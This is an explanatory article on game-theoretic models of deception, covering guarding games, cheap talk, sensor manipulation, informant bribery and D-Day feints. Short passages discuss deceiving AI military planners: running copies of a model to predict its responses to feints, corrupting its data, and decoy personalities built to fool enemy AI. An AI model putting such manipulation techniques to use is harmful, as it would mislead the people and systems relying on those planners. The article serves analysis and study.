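# Game-theoretic models of deceiving an optimizing adversary

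## How game theory describes deceiving a rational opponent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In its models of deception, a deceiver tries to mislead a planner by manipulating what the planner sees or believes. The planner, which may be a person, a headquarters or a computer program, chooses the best available action given what it believes.

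Software increasingly does part of the planning. The American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli militaries are adopting AI systems that support command decisions, and Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that this makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited proposals for AI-generated "personalities" that would run on decoy phones and fool enemy AI that looks for patterns in phone traffic, according to Peck (2026) in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*. A month later, Trevithick (2026) described deception as an emerging primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*.

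### Two targets and one guard

In a simple example, an attacker chooses one of two targets, A and B, and a defender chooses one to guard. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. An unguarded A is worth 2 to the attacker, an unguarded B is worth 1, and attacking a guarded target earns nothing. The attacker and defender are the players, and the amounts they gain or lose are their payoffs. The game is zero-sum because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

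| Attacker's payoff | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 2 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 |

A side that always makes the same choice does badly once its opponent has worked it out. If the attacker always goes for A, the defender will always be guarding it, and if the defender always guards A, the attacker will always take B. Both therefore need a mixed strategy, in which each chooses at random with fixed odds.

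If the defender guards A with probability q, an attack on A earns 2(1 − q) on average and an attack on B earns q. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by setting 2(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 2/3. Either attack then earns 2/3 on average. Similarly, if the attacker attacks A with probability p, the defender expects to lose 1 − p by guarding A and 2p by guarding B. The attacker does best by making these equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an expected loss of 2/3 again.

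So the attacker can guarantee an average gain of at least 2/3 whatever the defender does, and the defender can guarantee an average loss of no more than 2/3. The highest expected payoff a player can guarantee itself is its security value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can guarantee on its average loss. This number is the value of the game.

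The two mixtures also form an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The economist Vincent Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational* that equilibrium assumes rational individual decisions and, far more strongly, that the players' beliefs about each other are coordinated. The defender therefore has to calculate its best response correctly and also be right about what the attacker is doing.

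The attacker chooses the worse target two times out of three, because the better one is usually guarded. The attack avoids the guard five times out of nine. These successes involve no deception, because the guard was in the wrong place by chance, though the defender may still feel outwitted. A successful surprise attack is therefore weak evidence of deception. To judge whether a trick helped, one has to compare the result with the expected payoff of 2/3 that the attacker would have had without it.

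### Commitment and common knowledge

Suppose the defender has to credibly announce its odds in advance. Game theorists call this commitment, and a game in which a leader commits and a follower responds is a Stackelberg game. In the guarding game, announcing "A with probability 2/3" changes nothing, because the attacker still earns 2/3 from either target. The defender only has to keep secret where the guard stands today.

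Commitment starts to matter when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Suppose the attacker now values both targets at 1, while the defender still loses 2 at A and 1 at B. If they choose simultaneously, the defender guards A half the time, the attacker attacks A a third of the time, and the defender loses 2/3 on average. If the defender instead publicly commits to guarding A 51% of the time, the attacker chooses B because it is slightly more likely to be unguarded, and the defender's average loss drops to 0.51. The defender has steered the attacker with a true statement. A lot of what people loosely call deception works this way, through a policy that the other side knows and responds to rationally.

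All these calculations assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. If the defender wrongly believed that B was the more valuable target, it would guard B more, and its losses could exceed 2/3.

### What a rational planner does with evidence

Before any news arrives, the defender's prior probability that the attack is coming at A is 1/3. Suppose a scout then watches the roads and sees trucks heading for A in 80% of the cases where the attack is going to A, and in 20% of the cases where it is going to B. The attacker doesn't know about the scout and keeps to its usual odds.

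When the scout reports trucks, Bayes' rule gives the new probability, called the posterior, that A is the target. Trucks and an attack on A occur together with probability 1/3 × 0.8 = 4/15, and trucks and an attack on B with probability 2/3 × 0.2 = 2/15. The posterior for A is therefore 4/15 ÷ (4/15 + 2/15) = 2/3. If the scout reports an empty road, the same calculation gives 1/9. The defender should guard A when the scout sees trucks and B when the road is empty, which cuts its average loss by 60%, from 2/3 to 4/15.

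The scout will sometimes be wrong, and the defender will then hold a false belief for good reasons. Over many rounds, however, the defender's beliefs average out to the prior. Trucks appear 40% of the time and the road is empty 60% of the time, so the average belief is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/3. The same is true for any evidence, provided the planner knows how the evidence arises. Whoever controls the evidence can change such a planner's beliefs in individual cases but not on average. To shift the average, the deceiver needs the planner to be mistaken about how the evidence arises, for instance because it doesn't know that the trucks are empty.

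### Why talk between enemies should fail

Now suppose the attacker broadcasts a message naming one of the targets before it attacks. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because sending the message does not directly affect payoffs and commits neither player to anything. If the defender believed the message, the attacker would name B, hit A and receive a payoff of 2. A defender who expected this would guard A on hearing "B", and an attacker who expected that response would name B and hit B. This second-guessing could continue indefinitely, but the game has an equilibrium, which can be found with one more calculation.

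Suppose that after hearing a message, the defender believes the attack will come at A with probability p. Its expected loss is 1 − p if it guards A and 2p if it guards B, and it will choose the smaller. The smaller loss is 2/3 when p is 1/3 and less for every other p, so a message that moves the defender's belief away from 1/3 in either direction leaves the attacker with less than 2/3. The attacker can always secure 2/3 by attacking A with probability 1/3 and choosing its message by coin toss. So in equilibrium every message leaves the defender's belief at 1/3, and the defender guards A with probability 2/3 whatever it hears.

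Crawford gives the general argument. If a message gave the receiver useful information, the receiver's best response would raise its own payoff. In a game of pure conflict, that would lower the sender's payoff, so the sender would do better by making the message uninformative. This result is called a babbling equilibrium. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game all equilibria are uninformative.

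The argument leaves room for one kind of successful deception. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Joel Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have, and it does damage if another choice by the sender would have led the receiver to a better decision. On these definitions, a receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived by them, but deception can occur in equilibrium if the sender has private information and the receiver watches what the sender does. In poker, for example, a good player knows how often an opponent bets on a weak hand but still misjudges some of those bets. A bluff can therefore work in a particular hand even against a player whose beliefs about the opponent's strategy are entirely correct.

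Ignoring all information is safe only when all of it comes from the enemy. If a defender becomes suspicious of its own scout and stops listening, its loss rises from 4/15 back to 2/3, so the attacker gains from the suspicion even if nobody ever believes a lie. American commanders worry about something similar. A counter-intelligence official in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) warned that AI has made deception "scalable" and that every source of information will become increasingly suspect.

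### The puzzle

According to this theory, a free and unverifiable message from an enemy should have no effect. Crawford then remarks that "in the world, deception is common and succeeds, even in zero-sum games".

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Édouard Maurin describes a recent case from the night of 5 January 2025, when he was in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. His side didn't know who held a certain trench, but he knew that Russian forces were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, come out of a bunker and search the position. The call was almost pure cheap talk. It's not clear that the Russians believed it, but the deception didn't require them to. Checking the trench must have seemed a sensible precaution,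 and it exposed them to a drone they had apparently not considered.

Crawford describes a laboratory experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number to a receiver, who then picks one. The receiver does best by picking the true number, but the sender wants the pick to be higher than the truth by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. When the gap is 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the reports carry no information and receivers pick 3 regardless. The senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, so they were more honest than the equilibrium predicts. Receivers were too credulous, discounting the reports too little and picking higher numbers than was good for them.

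Another experiment, by Brocas and colleagues, shows how much reasoning players may need to reach equilibrium. There are three equally likely states, X, Y and Z. The first player learns only whether the state is Z, and the second learns only whether it is X. Each may bet or pass. If both bet, the first player gets 25 in X, 5 in Y and 20 in Z, while the second gets 0, 30 and 5. Otherwise, each gets 10. If the second player learns that the state is X, they will pass, because a bet would give them 0 instead of 10. So if the first player learns that the state isn't Z, they should expect the second to bet only in Y, where the first would get 5, and should pass too. The second player, on learning that the state isn't X, should therefore expect the first to bet only in Z, where the second would get 5, and should also pass. In equilibrium no bet takes place, but about half the subjects bet.

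The participants in these experiments were playing the game for the first time. Crawford says that with enough stationary repetition "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", so the experiments are most informative about deceptions that the planner has not seen before, which are common in wars and break-ins.

### Which assumption gives way

The argument that talk fails rests on four assumptions, and dropping any one of them lets deception back in.

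1. *Signals cost nothing.* A real division parked opposite target A is expensive, and an attacker who means to hit B would rather not spare it. The planner then has a reason to take the division seriously, and the deceiver has a reason to consider paying for one. Models of this kind are signalling games, in which an informed player acts or sends a signal and an uninformed player responds.
2. *The conflict is total.* Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender and a receiver whose interests overlap only in part. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of what it might know into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the interests, the more information gets through. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accordingly reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads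 to efficient outcomes. If the sender can also commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, it can do better still.
3. *Both sides know what game they are playing.* The planner may have the wrong values for its targets, or may never have considered one of the moves open to its opponent. A hypergame is a model in which each player acts on its own picture of the game, possibly a mistaken one.
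4. *Everybody reasons all the way to equilibrium.* People mostly take a few steps and stop, which is how Crawford's 2003 model of the D-Day landings explains the success of a feint. A planner that learns from experience has a related weakness if its opponent chooses what it experiences.

Only the fourth is a failure of reasoning, because under the other three the planner can reason correctly and still reach the wrong result.

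### Measuring the gain and the cost

Two quantities make such different cases comparable. The gain from deception is the deceiver's payoff with the deception minus its payoff in the same game without it. The loss from deception is what the deceiver gives up or risks to carry it out: forces, money, true information, or exposure if it has predicted the planner wrongly. Some models subtract this loss within the payoffs, so the gain is already net. Others omit it and so overstate the deceiver's benefit.

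In the guarding game, an attacker who says it will attack B and then attacks A earns 2 if the defender believes it, compared with 2/3 if it stays quiet and randomises. If the defender believes the message with probability c and otherwise sees through it and guards A, the attacker earns 2c on average, so lying is better only if c is above 1/3. If the defender always sees through the lie, the attacker earns nothing and would have done better to stay quiet. If the lie also requires a dummy force that reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5, c must exceed 7/12, or about 58%. Even a fairly small reduction can therefore make a deceiver depend heavily on predicting correctly whether the defender will believe it.

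Maurin, who now runs a company that develops decoys, proposes two tests of whether a decoy is profitable: whether the adversary spends more to engage it than the deceiver spent on it, and whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action. Russia's unarmed decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Against such interceptors, the drones easily pass the first test, but that advantage lasted only until the defender had a cheaper way to engage them. Ukraine now has an interceptor drone, the Sting, that costs $2,500.

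### Rational planners and predictable ones

"Rational" and "well-modelled" describe different things. *Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, 2024) calls a decision rational if it maximises the player's expected payoff given what the other players do. In practice, the planner has only its beliefs about what they do, and it can be rational even if those beliefs are false. A planner is well-modelled if the deceiver can predict its response to any given information. This depends on what the deceiver knows and implies nothing about how clever the planner is.

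An opponent's rationality can help the deceiver. The defender with the honest scout has one best response to trucks and another to an empty road. An attacker who discovers the scout, and knows that the defender has not noticed, can keep its trucks off the road, hit A and collect 2 every time. A less rational defender who sometimes disregarded the scout would be harder to exploit.

A predictable defender can still limit its losses, though. If it guards A with probability 2/3 and ignores all messages, it can publish its source code and still lose no more than 2/3 on average, as long as its random draws stay private. An attacker that can also foresee the draws takes A whenever the guard is at B and B whenever the guard is at A, and so averages 4/3, twice the value of the game.

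AI planners may be easier to model than human staffs. A deceiver with a copy of an AI planner, or access to its underlying model, could estimate how it would respond to a proposed feint by running it a thousand times and counting the responses. Nobody can do this with an enemy general staff. Such access is plausible. According to the Brennan Center, the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps select targets, integrates Anthropic's Claude, a commercial model, and the military also uses Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios.

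There are good reasons to doubt that it would be so simple. The deployed system has classified data and instructions that the public version lacks, and its owner can retrain it or make it randomise. It also usually recommends rather than decides, so a deceiver would have to predict the officer reading the recommendation too. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo, describes such systems as tools that generate recommendations for military decision-makers. Battlefield evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the bunker incident at Pokrovsk involved human soldiers, and Maurin says he has proposed but not observed that such tricks affect automated classifiers.

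## Showing and hiding defence units from an attacker's sensors

In the guarding game, the attacker was the deceiver. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, analysed a similar game in which the defender deceives the attacker, who is the planner.

The defender has three units to divide between two equally valuable targets, A and B, and the attacker chooses one target to strike. The attacker loses 0 if the strike meets no units, c1 if it meets one, c2 if it meets two and 1 if it meets all three, where 0 < c1 ≤ c2 < 1. The attacker wants to minimize this loss and the defender wants to maximize it, so the game is zero-sum. Most of what follows uses c1 = 0.4 and c2 = 0.8.

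### The value with no information

Suppose first that the attacker sees nothing. The defender can mass all three units at one target or split them two and one. If the attacker picks a target by coin toss, its expected cost is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 against massed units and (c1 + c2)/2 against split ones. The coin toss therefore keeps its expected cost at or below the larger of these two values.

The defender can guarantee the same amount by picking the arrangement with the larger average and tossing a coin to decide which target gets more units. The attacker's expected loss is then that average at either target. The value of the game is therefore the larger of (c1 + c2)/2 and 1/2. With the example numbers, the defender should split its units, and the attacker loses 0.6 on average.

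### When the defender controls everything the attacker sees

The defender can now reveal one unit while the others stay invisible. With two units at A and one at B, it might show the one at B, hoping that the attacker will avoid B, strike A and lose 0.8. Hespanha and his co-authors call an attacker naive if it avoids the target where it sees a unit, and blind if it ignores what it sees. An attacker can also follow a counter-deception policy and strike the target where the unit appears, on the theory that the defender is showing its weaker side.

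None of this changes the value of the game, because a blind attacker that tosses a coin still holds the defender to at most 0.6, and a defender that shows nothing still gets at least 0.6. In another equilibrium, the defender always shows a unit, half the time at the stronger target and half the time at the weaker one. Every sighting is then accurate, but none helps the attacker.

Deception is useful to the defender only when hiding doesn't work very well. A defender with perfect camouflage already gets 0.6 by hiding everything, so deception adds nothing. This explains a result that Hespanha and colleagues call paradoxical, that deception becomes useless when the defender's power to manipulate is high.

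### When the camouflage leaks

In the third version of the game, the attacker has a sensor at each target that reports whether it has detected any units there. It detects each shown unit with probability p and each hidden unit with a lower (or equal) probability q. If a target has n units, of which s are shown, the probability D that the sensor detects at least one is

D(n, s) = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

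Two hidden units therefore produce a detection with probability D(2, 0) = 2q − q², and a single shown unit produces one with probability D(1, 1) = p.

If q = 0.5 and the defender splits its units and hides them all, the sensor at the stronger target detects something 75% of the time and the sensor at the weaker target 50%. The attacker's best policy is then the naive one, with a coin toss when the two sensors agree.

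| Sensors detect units at | Probability | Attacker strikes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger target only | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | Weaker target | 0.4 |
| Weaker target only | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | Stronger target | 0.8 |
| Both or neither | 0.5 | Either, by coin toss | 0.6 on average |

The expected cost is 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. The sensors have saved the attacker 0.05.

If p = 0.75, the defender can undo this by showing the single unit at the weaker target. Each sensor then detects something 75% of the time, so the readings carry no information about which target is stronger, and the attacker's expected cost returns to 0.6 however it uses them. If p = 0.6, showing the unit raises the cost only to 0.57.

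If a unit is very visible (p = 0.9) and the defender always shows it, the weaker target sets off its sensor more often than the stronger one. A naive attacker's cost would be 0.63, but an attacker that had worked out the policy would reverse its rule and strike where the sensors detect something, lowering its cost to 0.57. The defender should therefore show the unit 62.5% of the time and hide it otherwise. The detection rate at the weaker target is then 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as at the stronger target, and the attacker's cost is 0.6 again.

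The paper calls the sensors reliable if two hidden units are at least as easy to detect as one shown unit, that is, if 2q − q² ≥ p. The general result depends on whether this condition holds. In the table, e stands for (c2 − c1) × [D(2, 0) − D(1, 1)], which is positive or zero when the sensors are reliable and negative when they aren't.

| Sensors | c1 + c2 | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's expected cost |
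|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Any | Naive | Splits and shows the single unit, or masses and hides all three | Larger of [c1 + c2 − e]/2 and [1 − D(3, 0)]/2 |
| Unreliable | At least 1 | Blind | Splits and shows the single unit some of the time | (c1 + c2)/2 |
| Unreliable | Below 1 | Sometimes naive, sometimes blind | Alternates at random between splitting with the single unit shown and massing with everything hidden | 1/2 − (1 − c1 − c2) × D(3, 0) / (2[D(3, 0) − e]) |

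The last formula holds when 1 − c1 − c2 is at most D(3, 0) − e. Otherwise the sensors are so poor that the defender masses and hides its units, and the cost is [1 − D(3, 0)]/2.

The bottom row describes a defender that can deceive but must give up a lot to do so. Let c1 = 0.2, c2 = 0.6, q = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Against a blind attacker, the defender would mass its units and get 0.5. But three hidden units set off the sensor 87.5% of the time, and the empty target never does. The defender can't disguise this difference because it has no unit to show at the empty target. If it could only hide its units, it would split them and get 0.35. Mixing in the deception raises this to about 0.41, which recovers a little over a third of the 0.15 it lost to the sensors.

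The sensors in this model detect whether a target has any units but not how many, which helps the deceiver. In the first example, they are worth most to the attacker at q = 0.5. At q = 0.9, they usually detect something at both targets and are worth only 0.018, the same as at q = 0.1. Sensors that counted units would make deception harder, because making one unit conspicuous doesn't make it look like two. The model also treats a shown unit as no more vulnerable than a hidden one, so it probably understates the drawbacks of deception.

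### The value of information as a ceiling

In the example with q = 0.5, the gain from deception is at most 0.05, which is exactly what the sensors were worth to the attacker. The attacker can always ignore the sensor readings and toss a coin, so deception can do no more than make the sensors useless. Hespanha's later book chapter on the same game, *Application and Value of Deception*, describes deception as a way to remove information content from observations.

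More generally, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, extend a theorem of Pęski's and conclude that more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game. It can hurt when the players' interests partly coincide. In an example they take from Bassan and colleagues, two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If both guess the same colour, each gets $2. If only one is right, that player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player picks the opposite of the first player's guess, and each expects $3. When both know it, they guess correctly and each get $2.

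The ceiling also depends on the attacker knowing that the defender may be choosing what it sees. Suppose the defender controls everything the attacker sees, and the attacker has never considered that a unit might be shown to influence its choice. The attacker will strike the stronger target every time and lose 0.8, which is 0.2 more than it would lose if it saw nothing.

A planner that can't calculate far enough also loses this protection. *Application and Value of Deception* gives the example of an opponent that looks only a fixed number of moves ahead. A stronger player can offer it moves that seem good within that horizon but turn out badly later. Human chess players used this tactic against early computer programs, even though both sides could see the whole board.

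Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, studied a version in which the deception lasts several turns. An attacker crosses a 4 × 4 grid towards two sites, only one of which is the real asset. The defender knows which, and each turn it reinforces one site while the attacker watches. The defender scores a point for each turn it reinforces the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it. The attacker initially believes that one site has an 80% chance of being real.

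In equilibrium, the defender wastes its first turn reinforcing the decoy 29% of the time if the unlikely site is the real one, and 16% of the time if the likely site is. An attacker that sees the first reinforcement go to the unlikely site should raise its probability that this site is real from 20% to 53%. With that belief, the attacker finds the two directions at a later fork in its route equally attractive.

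The defender's expected score is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knows from the start which asset is real. Pan and colleagues report this as a 19% improvement, but part of that comes from the attacker not having been told the answer, rather than from deception. A more useful comparison is with an attacker that can't see the reinforcements at all. It would go straight to the likelier site, the defender would put everything into the real one, and the score would be −16. The defender's equilibrium score is slightly worse than this, so the attacker still benefits somewhat from watching. The defender recovers 3.92 of the 4.6 points between the full-information score and the score against an attacker that sees nothing, or about 85%.

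### Jones' Lemma and the number of channels

So far, the attacker has had one sensor at each target, but intelligence agencies usually have more sources than that. A maxim known as Jones' Lemma holds that an adversary becomes harder to deceive as it acquires more channels of information, but that, within limits, it is more likely to believe a deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels. The maxim is attributed to R. V. Jones, a British physicist considered the father of scientific intelligence.

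Fuchs and Khargonekar (2011), in *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, turned this into a game between a drug dealer and the police. The dealer hides drugs in either a community centre or his own warehouse, and the police raid one of them. Each of the police's n informants correctly identifies the location with some fixed probability. The dealer can bribe informants, at a fixed price each, to name a location of his choice, but all the bribed informants must name the same one. The police know that he can bribe informants.

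The payoffs to the police, which the dealer wants to keep low, are as follows.

| | Police raid centre | Police raid warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in centre | 4 | 3 |
| Drugs in warehouse | 1 | 5 |

Without informants, the dealer uses the centre 80% of the time, the police raid it 40% of the time, and the value of the game to the police is 3.4. If the informants always know the truth and nobody can bribe them, the dealer chooses the centre and the police get 4. The informants are therefore worth 0.6 to the police, which is the most that bribery can take away.

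When the informants are perfect, the dealer has to bribe all of them or none, because a single honest dissenter would give him away. In equilibrium he still uses the centre 80% of the time, and then the informants truthfully name it. In the other 20% he uses the warehouse and pays all of them to name the centre. The police therefore hear the same report every time and learn nothing. The money he spends on bribes counts as a gain for the police, so the value rises to 3.4 plus a fifth of the total price of bribing everyone. Fuchs and Khargonekar call this extra amount the Jones' Cost. Once the total price exceeds 3, the dealer does better to give up deception, keep the drugs in the centre and accept a value of 4.

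Their formula gives these values for perfect informants:

| Informants | Bribe of 0.01 each | Bribe of 0.2 each | Bribe of 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.402 | 3.44 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.43 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 3.45 | 4 | 4 |

This supports the first half of the lemma, but the price per channel matters as much as the number of channels. Twenty-five informants are little use to the police if the dealer can bribe them for almost nothing. A planner that adds sources should ask how much an enemy would have to pay to corrupt each one, and whether one payment would corrupt several. The model has a separate cost for each informant, so it leaves out shared payments.

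The second half of the lemma holds less well, because the dealer's control of every channel stops the police from learning more but doesn't persuade them of anything. They know about the bribery, so a unanimous report never raises their estimate above the initial 80% chance that the drugs are in the centre.

The deceiver doesn't need to corrupt every source if the sources make mistakes anyway. Hespanha's *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security* considers a defender who uses N sensors to decide whether a computer is under attack. An enemy may have corrupted M of them, and the defender doesn't know which. Each corrupted sensor removes one honest reading and cancels another, so the probability of a wrong decision is roughly what it would be with N − 2M honest sensors. Eleven sensors with two corrupted are about as good as seven honest ones, and once the enemy controls half of the sensors,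 the defender may as well ignore them all.

The defender's best rule is usually to follow the majority of the sensors. But if the defender is almost certain that an enemy has tampered with them, the equilibrium may require it to sometimes do the opposite of what unanimous readings indicate. The readings could be unanimous because the enemy left the sensors alone, but also because the uncorrupted sensors made the same mistake as the corrupted ones.

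### Secrecy and deception against open disclosure

A defender could also tell the attacker what defence units it has. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, compare this with the use of plainclothes police. A station has either one patrol or two, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. The station loses nothing if the attacked district is protected. Otherwise, it loses 12 for district A or B and 2 for district C.

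If the station reveals how many patrols it has and commits to its patrol probabilities, it expects to lose 6 with one patrol and 1.5 with two. With two, it has to patrol C some of the time, because otherwise the attacker would go there. If the station instead puts one patrol in plain clothes whenever it has two, the attacker sees one patrol every day and can't tell whether there is a second. A and B remain the attacker's best targets, since it expects to gain 3 from either and only 2 from C. On days with two patrols, the station can therefore guard A and B completely and lose nothing. Its average loss falls from 3.75 to 3.

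Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, secrecy is never worse for the defender than open commitment. When the game is not zero-sum, open commitment can be better. For example, if the station gains 8 from stopping an attack in C, a strong station that announces its odds can draw the attacker to C and expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0 under secrecy.

The station in this example can hide a patrol but can't fake one. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, let the defender lie. In each period, the defender pays for either short-term measures, such as police patrols, or capital defences that partly last into the next period. It then announces its choice truthfully, keeps it secret or lies about it. Lying costs more than secrecy, and telling the truth costs nothing.

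They find that secrecy or deception can beat disclosure when the defender has private information and the cost of attacking is neither very low nor very high. Otherwise the cost alone determines whether the attacker attacks. In one of their cases an attack costs 8. The attacker can expect to gain 10 from a target with new capital defences but only 6.67 from one with patrols, so patrols deter it. Nine defenders in ten can run patrols at no extra cost. The tenth would have to pay 4, perhaps because its voters dislike patrols, so it builds capital defences and pays 2 to claim that it has patrols. The attacker knows that a tenth of such claims are false, but it still expects to gain only 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 from attacking. It therefore doesn't attack, although attacking the lying defender would have been worthwhile. By the next period the attacker has discovered the lie, but the capital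 defences have built up enough to deter it.

Zhuang and colleagues remark that such equilibria were "relatively rare and difficult to obtain" compared with how often defenders use secrecy and deception in practice. They suspect this is partly because game theory assumes full rationality and common knowledge. Another likely reason is that their algorithm searches only for equilibria in which nobody randomises. Such a search would find no equilibrium in the game with three defence units.

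## D-Day: feints and false messages about where an attack will come

In 1944 the Allies faced the attacker's problem in the guarding game. They could invade France at the Pas de Calais, which offered the shortest sea crossing and route to Germany, or in Normandy, and the Germans could not be at full strength in both. Economists have built two models of deception based on this case. In one, the attacker misleads the defender with real forces that it then can't use elsewhere. In the other, the attacker tells lies that require no resources, and they work because some defenders are not fully rational.

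The Allies chose to land in Normandy. To keep German troops at Calais, they ran a deception called Operation Fortitude, built around an army group that existed mostly on paper. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) describes how the group had a real commander, General George Patton, while double agents reported on its movements and radio operators sent scripted messages between its units. Inflatable tanks and dummy landing craft stood in for its equipment. According to *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), the Allies also held real exercises nearby and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. After the landings on 6 June, 19 German divisions stayed at Calais because the German high command thought Normandy was a diversion. A month later, Hitler was still telling his commanders to expect a second landing.

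### Feints with real forces

In Hendricks and McAfee's model, the attacker has one unit of force to divide between two places, A and B. It sends a share x to A and the rest to B. The attacker knows how much each battle matters, with weight w on A and 1 − w on B. The defender doesn't, and initially thinks either place is equally likely to be the more important one. The defender also has one unit of force to divide, but first receives a signal, such as an intelligence assessment, that names either A or B as the place where the attacker is stronger. The signal names A with probability p(x), which rises with x from p(0) = 0 to p(1) = 1. It is symmetric between the two places, so p(1/2) = 1/2.

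Let s be the share of its force that the defender sends to A after a signal of A, and t the share it sends to A after a signal of B. At each place, the attacker scores its own force minus the defender's. Weighting the two scores by importance and adding them gives an expected payoff of

(2w − 1) × [x − p(x)s − (1 − p(x))t].

If only A matters, w is 1 and the payoff is the attacker's force at A minus the average force it meets there. The defender wants to be strong wherever the important battle is. It may also be risk-averse, in which case it splits its force unless it is very sure where that battle will be.

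If an attacker sends its whole force to its real target, the signal always identifies that target, so the defender matches the force in full and the attacker's payoff is 0. To create any doubt, the attacker has to send part of its force to the place it cares less about, mainly to affect the signal.

In most signalling models, everyone wants to look like the same type. For example, every established firm wants potential competitors to think its costs are low. With feints, each type wants to look like its opposite. The Allies were going to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect them at Calais, but if they had been going to Calais, they would have wanted the Germans to expect them in Normandy.

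The size of the feint depends on the shape of p(x). If p(x) = x, sending 70% of the force to A produces a signal of A 70% of the time. Hendricks and McAfee call a signal noisy if p(x) is closer to 50% than x is, and revealing if p(x) is closer to 0% or 100% than x is.

Suppose that only one place matters and that a noisy signal is correct with probability p(x) = 2x − 3x² + 2x³, where x is the share of the attacker's force at its real target. Moving the first tenth of the force away from the target lowers the chance of a correct signal by 17 percentage points, from 100% to 83%. Reducing the share at the target from 60% to 50% lowers it by only 5 points. Because the first part of the feint reduces the signal's accuracy more than later parts do, the attacker makes only a small feint. If the defender is risk-neutral (it cares only about its average result), the attacker sends 79% of its force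 to the real target and the signal is right 69% of the time. The defender can work out exactly how large the feint is, but it can't tell which of the two forces is the feint.

A revealing signal such as p(x) = 3x² − 2x³ has the opposite shape. Moving the first tenth of the force away from the target lowers the chance of a correct signal by only 3 points, while going from 60% to 50% lowers it by 15. A small feint is nearly useless, so an attacker that feints at all uses more than half its force. The attacker randomises, because if it feinted every time, the defender would read the signal backwards. In this example, it either sends everything to its target or feints by sending a quarter there and three quarters to the other place. The feint makes the signal wrong 84% of the time. The defender sends 94% of its force wherever the signal points, and both of the attacker's choices then earn about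 0.056. Hendricks and McAfee give the example of an American football play in which the whole offensive line runs one way while the quarterback, hiding the ball, jogs alone the other way.

The defender's attitude to risk also matters. With the revealing signal, it changes how often the attacker feints but not the attacker's payoff. The attacker feints 59% of the time against a risk-neutral defender, and the signal then carries no information. It feints only about 7% of the time against a cautious defender that divides its force in proportion to its probabilities. With the noisy signal, caution hurts the defender. The cautious defender hedges after every signal, so the attacker can cut its feint from 21% of its force to about 9%, and the attacker's payoff rises from 0.096 to 0.18.

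Unlike with cheap talk, ignoring the signal doesn't help the defender here. If the defender ignored it, the attacker would stop wasting force on feints, the signal would become accurate, and the defender would want to use it again.

### Why a sharper sensor can help the attacker

The table compares five signals, again with one important place and a risk-neutral defender.

| Signal | Share of force sent to the real target | Attacker's expected payoff |
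|---|---|---|
| A coin toss unless the attacker sends everything to one place | Nearly all | 0.5 |
| Noisy: p(x) = 2x − 3x² + 2x³ | 79% | 0.096 |
| Dividing line: p(x) = x | Any share earns the same | 0 |
| Revealing: p(x) = 3x² − 2x³ | All or 25% | 0.056 |
| Always names the place with the larger force | All or just under half | 0.25 |

An attacker that never feints gets 0, so these payoffs are also its gains from deception. As in the game with three defence units, deception can at most make the signal useless. The defender would then split its force evenly, and the attacker would get 0.5.

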